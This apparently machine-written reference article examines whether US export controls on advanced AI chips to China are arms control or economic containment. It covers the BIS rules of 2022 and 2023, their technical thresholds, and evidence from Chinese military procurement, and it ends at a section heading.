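# US chip export controls on China: arms control or economic containment?

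## What arms control is, and how export controls on chips work

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful computing chips and the machines that make them. These chips supply most of the processing power, or compute, that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The US government cited Chinese military use of AI as one of its main reasons for the rules. Some analysts see the rules as a form of arms control that one side imposes on the other, while others, along with the Chinese government, see them as an attempt to hold back an economic rival.

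The disagreement matters for diplomacy. A government that believes it faces arms control can ask what it would have to do or give up for the limits to become mutual. It would have much less reason to bargain if it believed the aim was containment, an effort to hold back its overall growth, because no military concession would settle the matter. The chances of a compute limit (an agreed ceiling on the chips a state may hold or the computing power it may use for AI) therefore depend partly on which description is right and partly on which one Beijing believes.

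### What strategists mean by arms control

The modern idea of arms control took shape around 1960. Talks on general disarmament had produced nothing since 1945, and a circle of American academics began to look for something more modest. Their most lasting book was *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin. In Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Michael Krepon compares Schelling and Halperin's definition with others and calls it the most widely used. Their definition starts from the claim that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding unwanted war, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control is military cooperation to serve those interests.

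This definition requires a second party, but it doesn't require fewer weapons. Larsen (2009) points out in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security* that two states might even agree to more of a certain weapon if that made a crisis less dangerous. Nor does the definition require goodwill. Schelling and Halperin thought that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims, and Hedley Bull, another founder of the field, wrote of cooperation between "antagonistic pairs of states". Robert Bowie, writing in the same years, counted as arms control any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their "military capability or potential". The word "potential" is useful here because a chip is not a weapon but may well be military potential.

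Timothy W. Crawford gives the strictest definition in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*. "Unilateral arms control is an oxymoron," he writes, because arms control implies reciprocity and restraints that both sides have accepted. He considers the term a euphemism when people apply it to the disarmament that the United Nations forced on Iraq in the 1990s. Under his definition, the chip controls are clearly not arms control.

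The best argument for calling the chip controls arms control, though, comes from an older and harsher tradition. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the purposes of arms control by what people think causes wars. Those who blame the arms industry and its political allies want disarmament. Those who blame particular weapons, especially ones that reward whoever strikes first, want stability. Those who blame particular states want advantage, which means keeping dangerous technology from aggressive countries and keeping the defenders of the status quo ahead. Sparta pulled down the walls of Athens, Rome disarmed Carthage, and the victors of 1918 limited the German army at Versailles, all without waiting for the other side to be willing.

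The argument has two weaknesses. Most of the article's modern examples are agreements, however lopsided, and when one side sought an advantage in them, the other could refuse. During negotiations on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, the Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each side two sites.

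The other weakness is in the theory. Scholars who favour advantage draw partly on the idea that war becomes more likely when a rising power catches up with the leading one. If that is true, slowing the rising power's whole economy prevents war, and arms control and containment become the same policy. Defending the chip controls on this ground concedes much of Beijing's case. A narrower defence, based on the danger of something specific the Chinese military would do with the chips, works better.

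### Four policies under one name

Much of the confusion comes from using "arms control" for four different policies.

The clearest case of arms control is an agreed limit on weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan cut their battleship fleets to fixed ratios and stopped building new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the Western Pacific, which left Japan stronger near home. Crawford notes that the navies then shifted their spending to aircraft carriers, so even a successful limit can move competition to other weapons.

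A country can limit its own weapons without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons overseas, and would stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on its ships in normal times. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar Soviet pledges. The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons abroad at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, and destroyed around 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding, and as impossible to verify. Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700, so outsiders had no firm baseline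 for measuring the Soviet cuts, and in 2005 the US State Department was still complaining that Russia had not accounted for them.

Peter Grier, in a 2011 article excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, concluded from this episode that unilateral arms control "turned out not to be an oxymoron". He disagrees with Crawford less than it seems, because Crawford allows for a state that moves first to prompt a matching move, as Bush hoped to do. Both writers also mean a state that limits itself. A limit on a rival's military capability that the rival has not consented to is better called "imposed arms control".

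In supplier denial, the countries that make a technology agree not to sell it to others. Crawford counts this as arms control too, and his purest example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies founded in 1987 to stop the export of ballistic missile technology. It grew to thirty-three members, including Russia, and China and India promised to follow its rules as non-members. The reciprocity that Crawford insists on exists among the sellers, and buyers get nothing in return unless someone offers it. Buyers did get something under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to reduce their own arsenals. Non-proliferation, the effort to stop more states from acquiring a capability, usually rests on a supplier agreement,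 a treaty or both. Some writers see the chip controls as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime.

Containment, unlike arms control, targets a rival's growth whether or not that growth is military. Some American politicians defend it openly. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer argued that the trade deficit with China helps Beijing build up its military, and concluded, "We've got to stop everything going to China." Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno quote him in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) as an example of where such reasoning leads. This reasoning starts from a real difficulty. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the civilian economy and the armed forces share technology and resources, which makes it hard to name a Chinese technology firm that could never help the army. But if every civilian capability counts as a military one, even the broadest limits count as arms control,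 and the term no longer distinguishes them from containment.

### How the American controls work

Three US departments restrict exports. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles goods with both civilian and military uses, including chips, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, whose core is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of restricted items with a code number for each (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

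Exporters of restricted items must first apply to BIS for a licence, which is permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For some destinations and goods, it applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows a special reason. A licence requirement is therefore not always a ban, and a government can change how much trade it allows by deciding applications differently, without changing the list of restricted items.

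An export can require a licence because of the item, its end use or its end user. Under item controls, BIS describes a product in technical terms, and any product that fits the description needs a licence for certain countries, whoever the buyer is. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. For example, an ordinary component may need a licence if the seller knows it will go into a missile. End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. Their main instrument is the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that may not receive American goods or technology without a licence.

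Each of these controls has a weakness. A manufacturer can design a product that falls just below a technical threshold, as the American chip designer Nvidia did for the Chinese market. A seller seldom knows what happens to the goods after delivery. And a company on the Entity List can close and reopen under another name. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while exposing one may take years. They also show that the Entity List has expanded beyond military matters. Washington has put Chinese firms on it for breaking sanctions on Iran and for helping to police the Uyghurs, as well as for arming Russia.

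American law would have little hold on chips if it stopped at the border, because much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. Congress wrote one version of it into statute for Iran in 2024, and the text, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, shows how such a rule works. It sets two conditions:

- The product must come from specified American technology or software, or from a factory that is itself the product of such technology. One major piece of equipment in the factory is enough.
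- Someone must know that the product is going to Iran, or into goods made there.

When both conditions hold, the foreign manufacturer needs an American licence, even if the product never enters the United States. The chip rules apply the same logic to other products and destinations. Their reach is very wide because almost no chip factory can operate without American tools or design software. None of America's partners has a comparable rule.

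### The grounds that the law allows

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress had the rivalry with China in mind and, as Cremean observes, drafted the act broadly so that agencies could interpret it broadly. Its opening statement of policy lists many reasons officials can cite for controlling exports.

Congress listed military reasons for export controls first. The government may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" in ways that harm American security, and it may control items to keep "destabilizing numbers or types" of conventional weapons out of foreign hands. These aims are framed in terms of stability, but Congress also wanted to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, which is about advantage. The government may also impose controls for foreign policy reasons, including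 human rights and democracy.

Both sides of the dispute can quote the economic clauses. Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and it listed a stronger defence industry among the purposes of control. A critic can fairly call those economic grounds. But the clause on leadership mainly limits controls. It ties leadership to the ability of American firms to compete in world markets, and it requires the government to keep checking that its controls do not damage that leadership. The government may impose controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. Slowing a rival's economy for its own sake is not among the listed purposes. An administration that wanted to do so would have to justify it on grounds of military potential or technological leadership,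 though both phrases can be read very broadly.

The act also discourages unilateral controls, which the U.S. Code says should be limited to protecting specific American interests. It describes controls shared by several countries as "most effective", and the President must seek the cooperation of other governments, which in practice means other suppliers. The statement of policy doesn't mention the target country's consent or what that country could do to have a control lifted. In the terms used above, Congress created an instrument of supplier denial. A president may use the controls as leverage in negotiations, but the statement doesn't require this.

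### Why chips offer a point of control

Most AI controls so far apply to hardware. Cremean describes the few controls on AI software as narrow, and adds that open-source software complicates matters further. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy the file at almost no cost, whereas every chip has to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and a second chip costs about as much to make as the first.

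Few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors, and two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, are among the leading suppliers of the design software. The important suppliers are all in the United States or countries friendly to it, so a handful of governments could in principle cut off the supply.

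AI developers also need chips in bulk, because a large training run uses thousands of them together. Developers who use older chips in place of newer ones need even more. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that it takes 3,000 or more of Nvidia's export-grade H800 chips to match 1,000 of its H100s. A missile programme may need only a few smuggled parts, but an AI laboratory has to find, house and power thousands of chips.

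AI requires chips in bulk, which makes large-scale evasion expensive and easier to notice but not impossible, so it is uncertain how much this helps enforcers. Reporters cited by Lind and Mastanduno found that a shipment of chips can usually fit in a shoebox, so smugglers can move even the thousands needed for a supercomputer. Other journalists traced about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China during the second Trump administration. Customers can also rent computing power abroad without importing anything.

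### The Cold War precedent

The West ran a comparable embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal arrangement in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed to deny the bloc militarily useful technology. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it for China. First, control lists grow. Officials set out to block a few critical items but kept adding more, until the Pentagon was defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Second, controlled technology leaks. A Japanese and a Norwegian company sold Moscow the milling machines that made its submarines quieter, and the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade. Third, allies quarrel. The most bitter dispute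 came in the early 1980s, when Washington tried to apply its sanctions to European firms and European governments told the firms to ignore them. Lind and Mastanduno expect China to be the harder case, because it trades heavily with every supplier and its companies can put foreign technology to work in a way that Soviet factories could not. They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. The evidence for this is thinner than the decades of records on leaks and allied disputes. It consists mostly of impressive Chinese products and the opinions of people in the industry, and nobody can observe what the same firms would have built with all the chips they wanted.

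### Five tests

The definitions above suggest five questions to ask about any control, though few controls raise all five at once. The questions are this reference's own, not an established test. Those about aim and object help distinguish imposed arms control from containment. Those about reciprocity and relief show how much a control differs from a negotiated limit, and the one about checking shows whether such a limit could hold.

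1. Is the aim to reduce danger? For Schelling and Halperin arms control serves to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Official statements are some evidence of aim. What officials do when security and money pull in different directions is better evidence.

2. Is the thing limited military? Bowie's "potential" lets in goods with civilian uses, and a chip can serve a hospital as well as an army. The question is then how closely the control follows the military use, and how much ordinary commerce it stops on the way.

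3. Does the limiting side accept any limit? The Washington treaty and the missile-defence treaty both bound the United States. A control that binds only the rival can still reduce danger, but by the definitions of Bull, Bowie and Crawford it is not arms control in the ordinary sense.

4. Can the target earn relief? Bargaining needs something to trade. During the Cold War some State Department officials wanted to ease technology controls in order to win Soviet agreement to arms control measures. Lind and Mastanduno count such flexibility among CoCom's troubles, because companies could not plan around it and allies distrusted it. A control that Washington will trade away is useful to its negotiators and unreliable as a barrier.

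5. Can compliance be checked? The pledges of 1991 show that restraint is possible without inspection, at the price of arguments that were still going on fourteen years later. With chips the question arises twice: whether the United States can tell where its exports end up, and whether each side could count the other's chips under an agreement.

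## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS created the chip controls with a rule announced on 7 October 2022 and rewrote the part on chips a year later. Both times it explained its reasons at length. Those explanations are the main record of the official aim, and the technical limits show which goods the controls stopped in practice. The limits do not perfectly match the stated aim, and much of the dispute over American intent comes from that mismatch.

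### The stated reasons

In the preamble to its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China's armed forces were using advanced chips and supercomputers to make decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and electronic warfare. It said Chinese weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear weapons and on hypersonic and other advanced missiles, and that the authorities were using AI surveillance tools to track Chinese citizens.

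Most of these reasons fit the aim of reducing military danger, but surveillance is a human rights concern and has little to do with preventing war. BIS also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is at least as much an economic ambition as a military one.

The evidence in the preamble is strongest for supercomputers. BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek. One of the 28 was the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had concluded in 2015 that the university had used American processors to build two Tianhe supercomputers, and it believed the machines were being used for nuclear explosive work. BIS gave no example as detailed as this for the use of AI in military decision-making or electronic warfare.

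The October 2022 rule went considerably further than the purpose officials described to the press. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

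### The legal form of the control

Every entry on the Commerce Control List carries a reason for control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the new chips under "Regional Stability". The phrase sounds like arms control, but it is weak evidence of the rules' aim because the label also had a practical advantage. BIS could write a Regional Stability control that applied to China alone, while the usual national security control is much wider. BIS had mistakenly applied a national security control to some related technology, and a commenter pointed out that exporters now needed licences for every country except Canada. BIS removed that control the following year in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

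BIS also called the control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a multilateral export control regime adopted one. In 2023 it said it would submit the items to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of supplier states that succeeded CoCom. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so adoption was unlikely. A multilateral control would not have helped China, because more governments would have restricted sales to it. In terms of the five tests, the promise concerned cooperation among sellers. It did not limit American computing power or give Beijing anything to bargain for.

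The licensing policy matters most for judging what the rules were aimed at. BIS set a presumption of denial for nearly all applications to send these chips to China, whether the buyer was a hospital, a video company or a missile institute. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the policy covered even an American company running a data centre in China. He wrote that it was legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. BIS still expected exporters to file about 1,600 more licence applications a year.

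A narrower control in the same rule required exporters to get a licence for many less powerful chips if they knew the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about ten and a half metres on each side. This control matched the documented military cases more closely than the general ban on powerful chips did. But BIS expected its new end-use provisions to produce only five extra licence applications a year, so the general ban accounted for most of the rule's effect.

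BIS did offer Chinese companies one way to improve their position, in a companion rule released the same day. American officials conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that they exist and are using the goods as promised. Checks in China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. Under the new policy, if the government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to trade with. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving it to the Entity List. BIS added 31 companies to the Unverified List that day and removed nine that had met its requirements. This policy comes closer to arms control than anything in the chip rule itself, because it offered relief in return for a Chinese action that officials could observe. But the relief applied only to a company's status on the list, and a company that passed every check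 still faced the presumption of denial if it wanted an advanced AI chip.

### Sullivan's speech

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it at a technology summit in Washington. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

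Under the old approach, officials raised the limits as technology advanced, so competitors could buy better goods each year while staying behind. For example, a company commenting on the 2022 rule mentioned that the threshold in an older control on computers, which used a weighted measure of computing speed, was about to rise from 29 to 70. According to Allen, the Biden administration intended to hold the new chip thresholds constant. As American chips improved, the gap between what Americans and Chinese could buy would widen without further rule changes.

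This is difficult to reconcile with arms control. Arms control agreements set a level, such as a number of battleships or missile-defence sites, and each side can tell when it has been reached. "As large as possible" sets no such level, so China could do nothing to satisfy it. Sullivan also said the new controls on Russia had shown that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and eventually degrading their forces. That is a military purpose, but one that fits a country competing for advantage.

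Sullivan's speech can also be read more mildly. Protecting technology was only one of his four pillars. The other three, investing at home, attracting talent and working with allies, would extend the American lead without taking anything from China. He also said that a select few technologies would matter most, which is narrower than opposing Chinese growth in general. But he called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative too, and he described the country's edge in science and technology as both a domestic and a national security issue. If leadership itself is a matter of security, military and economic aims become very hard to separate.

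BIS later tied the speech to the rule, which makes it hard to dismiss as rhetoric. When a commenter quoted the "sliding scale" passage, BIS replied that Sullivan had been previewing policy and that the controls were consistent with it. BIS then gave the reason for the controls as the speed of advances that China could use for sensitive military purposes and human rights abuses. Officials evidently saw no conflict between seeking the largest possible lead and keeping the controls focused on military uses.

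### Why the rule caught the A100 but not the A800

The 2022 rule had two main conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both.

The first was processing power, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip could reach the limit with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS accepted the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but excluded any speed a chip gained by skipping zeros in the data.

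The second condition set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly pass results to each other. Allen explained that the government targeted fast links because it meant to restrict chips designed for large data centres but not those in video game consoles.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, met both conditions. Its specifications list 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the limit. Its link to other Nvidia chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed in the rule. BIS probably set the thresholds with the A100 in mind, since they match the chip so closely. BIS had already sent letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD to stop them selling their top AI chips to China. The letters became public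 on 1 September.

Nvidia responded with the A800. It performs the same 312 trillion operations per second as the A100, so its score is also 4,992, but its link runs at 400 gigabytes per second, a third slower. The rule covered only chips that met both the score and link-speed conditions, so the A800 needed no licence under this entry. BIS had foreseen that a chipmaker might cap the speed with software that the buyer could remove, so the rule also counted chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 avoided this provision because its slower link was permanent.

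This was a poor result for a control aimed at AI training. A slower link slows the exchange of results between chips, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less. Within a year, BIS concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 rule took effect on 17 November. BIS dropped the link test, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), although BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that it was keeping it. Processing power became the main test under a new name, total processing performance (TPP). Companies had complained that "operation" lacked a proper definition, and BIS agreed. The new definition counts the basic step in AI arithmetic, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations.

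After the link test was removed, a high TPP was enough to require a licence. The A800's slower connection no longer exempted it, and its TPP of 4,992 was over the limit.

A TPP limit of 4,800 alone would have left another way around the rule, because a company could have sold twice as many chips of half the power. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each part would have had a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres, so its density would have been the same. A designer can lower the density only by getting less performance out of each square millimetre, and the buyer then needs more silicon for the same computing power.

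The new limits came in two tiers, which the trade publication Export Compliance Daily set out in figures. A chip belonged to the upper tier if either of these was true:

- Its TPP was 4,800 or more.
- Its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

Chips that missed the upper tier still belonged to the lower tier if they met one of two other conditions:

- Their TPP was at least 2,400 but below 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
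- Their TPP was at least 1,600, with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Exporters of lower-tier chips could use a new exception instead of applying for a full licence, but they had to notify BIS before shipping to China. BIS said a well-resourced buyer could still use these chips to train large AI systems. The legal summary *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that BIS also excluded from the controls chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempted many ordinary graphics chips and kept the controls more focused on large-scale AI.

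Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, to fall below both tiers. The H20 is a reduced version of the H100, the successor to the A100. Its reported performance of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for chips of moderate density. The tier's other test required a density of at least 3.2, and the H20, with an area of 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 2.9.

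| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, so the second rule made Nvidia give up much more performance than the first. But because BIS had removed the link test, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full connection speed, more than twice that of the A800. Neither rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory, and Nvidia made the H20 faster than the H100 in this respect. Fast memory matters particularly for running a finished model, whereas BIS had written its limits around training.

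BIS had learned from public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, so it also began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips to several dozen more countries. It would presume approval for most of these countries, but denial for Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. Using the arms embargo list made the policy look more like arms control, since Washington was treating advanced AI chips rather like weapons. But BIS still treated Chinese companies according to their nationality, wherever they operated and whatever they made.

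BIS's stated reasons also shifted. In 2022 its case relied heavily on supercomputers. In 2023 it put more weight on "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones, which it said might help an army recognise targets, guide hypersonic weapons, direct unmanned combat systems and carry out cyber attacks. The new rationale fits the chip thresholds much better, because they select chips for AI training, but it is also more speculative, because it depends on what future models could do for Chinese forces.

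### The dispute over intent

Allen's report, published within days of the 2022 rule, is the best-known argument that the United States had changed its strategy. He described four measures that worked together: the government blocked sales of AI chips, kept Chinese designers from using American design software and foreign factories, restricted the tools for making chips, and restricted the components for making those tools. Each measure covered a gap in the others. For example, Nvidia had an estimated 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and a ban on those sales alone would have sent its customers to Chinese competitors. Allen called the result a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry.

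Allen thought the policy wise and explained it largely in military terms, though that phrase reads like an admission of containment. Washington had already tried to separate military buyers from civilian ones. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but according to Allen, the university bought the chips through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. In his view, military-civil fusion made it impossible to target China's army effectively without also targeting its commercial industry.

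He also denied that the United States was trying to damage China's overall economy. He wrote that the technology controls on Russia earlier that year were meant to cause a recession, whereas these were aimed at a limited set of targets, and that the banned chips were a fairly small part of market demand. The 2022 rule therefore doesn't fit the charge that Washington wanted to stop China's growth in general very well, though it does fit the charge that Washington wanted to hold back China's AI industry. Allen summed up the message to Beijing as "We and our allies are going there. You can't come."

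In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, found little evidence for the military case for the controls. A commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. If China needed better chips for AI weapons, they added, it could probably make them, though more slowly and at significant cost.

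BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not rely on the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that engineers use to design weapons. The point about supercomputers is stronger, because a missile that carries an old processor may still have been designed with months of simulation on a powerful machine. Allen writes that Chinese military equipment is extremely reliant on American chips, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the commenter, because those chips could be years old and much less powerful than an A100.

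Even if the sceptics are right about today's weapons, the real motive may not have been economic, since officials may have believed in a future military danger and overestimated it. Allen thought they did believe in the danger, and he took the rule as a sign that the administration considered the "hype" about AI's importance for national security to be real. BIS denied any protectionist purpose. It told commenters that the rules were not "protective trade measures", that it valued continued trade with China and that it had not meant to affect China's production of older chips. The choice of goods gives this denial some support. Nvidia, an American company, lost sales under the rules, and a government that simply wanted to protect its industry would be unlikely to begin by banning its most successful exports.

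But BIS also wrote that the best policy both restricts China's access to key technologies and promotes American and allied leadership. Congress had just provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and Sullivan boasted that this was more than the Manhattan Project had cost in real terms. The United States was expanding its own capability while denying the same capability to China. This can fairly be called an arms race policy or a technology race policy, and the two are hard to tell apart when the same chips are used in both races.

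The official case therefore rests mostly on the claim that nobody can separate civilian buyers from military ones. BIS said that military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify sales that would serve only civilian uses. Sullivan went further in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". His claim would justify controls on far more than chips, while BIS's implies that the government should still separate the two where it can, as BIS did when it exempted many consumer chips.

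The 2015 episode is good evidence for the moderate version, because it shows that a list of forbidden buyers didn't stop a determined military university. It doesn't show that most AI chips sold to China ended up with the army, and neither rule contains an estimate of how many did.

The argument also implies that civilian sales should be allowed to resume if Washington can reliably tell who uses the chips. BIS made no such offer in either rule. It would have been hard to make one in 2022, when American officials were still struggling to get Chinese permission for ordinary end-use checks. It would also have conflicted with Sullivan's aim, because even closely inspected sales to civilian buyers would have reduced the American lead.

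## Whether the controls reach the Chinese military

BIS did not estimate how many AI chips the Chinese military was buying, but researchers and journalists have tried to work it out by reading thousands of the military's purchase notices. Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes all of China's main armed services, advertise many of their purchases so that companies can bid, and the notices often name the chip. Researchers and journalists agree that the PLA wants American chips and has kept looking for them since the ban. They also keep finding small orders, and a national ban is much better at stopping large orders than small ones.

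### What the PLA has tried to buy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the first big study, *Silicon Twist*, in June 2022, four months before the first chip rule. CSET researchers went through 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the researchers found no public order for a high-end Chinese-designed AI chip.

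Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen servers, and the real total was probably higher. Over the same months, the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, and any of them could have included AI products. The researchers also could not confirm that the 97 chips had arrived.

CSET found that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from any government. None of the seven suppliers was on an American blacklist, and the PLA also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that themselves used American chips. CSET concluded that Washington couldn't solve the problem by blacklisting buyers and should control chips by their technical features. It also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American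 chip industry. That October, BIS introduced controls based on technical features, which amounted to an embargo on the most powerful chips despite CSET's warning.

A newer study covers the years before and after the ban. In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records named a chip model. The A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

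These are counts of records, and one record may cover a single chip or hundreds. Some also date from before the ban, when the sales were legal. Although WireScreen's title uses the word "acquiring", the records stop when a supplier agrees to deliver, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That overstates his evidence. Hundreds of notices and awards make it very likely that many chips arrived, but some of the tenders failed.

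Those failures are the best evidence that the controls had some effect. After 2022 the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's cyber force, could not complete some purchases of American chips and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello estimated that the PLA needed about a year to adapt. It relaxed some technical requirements and bought through new suppliers, some of them shell companies with one employee. It also began to rent computing time, and one logistics force signed a 20-million-yuan agreement with a commercial provider. Under such an agreement the chips stay in a civilian data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

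American officials can blacklist suppliers, but they do it slowly. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a Tianjin company, Sitonholy, that won a contract with a cyber force unit in 2022 while it was an official Nvidia partner. The Commerce Department did not sanction it until 2024. Officials also have many suppliers to watch. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organisations among the winners of 2,857 AI contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024.

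The most recent evidence is mostly about universities. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the research group C4ADS, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (November 2026), based on 26 procurement and corporate records from that year, reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an had bought two H200s, an improved version of the H100, from a local supplier. The university works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported an earlier purchase of two more and noted that the notices for both purchases were no longer publicly available.

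Not all of this should be counted as military use. The two H200s in the Reuters story went to the university's management school. C4ADS's list of purchases includes equipment for a hospital's AI platform and for remote control of a container terminal. A defence university also teaches ordinary subjects, and a procurement notice rarely shows whether the machine is for military work.

### Huawei chips and DeepSeek models

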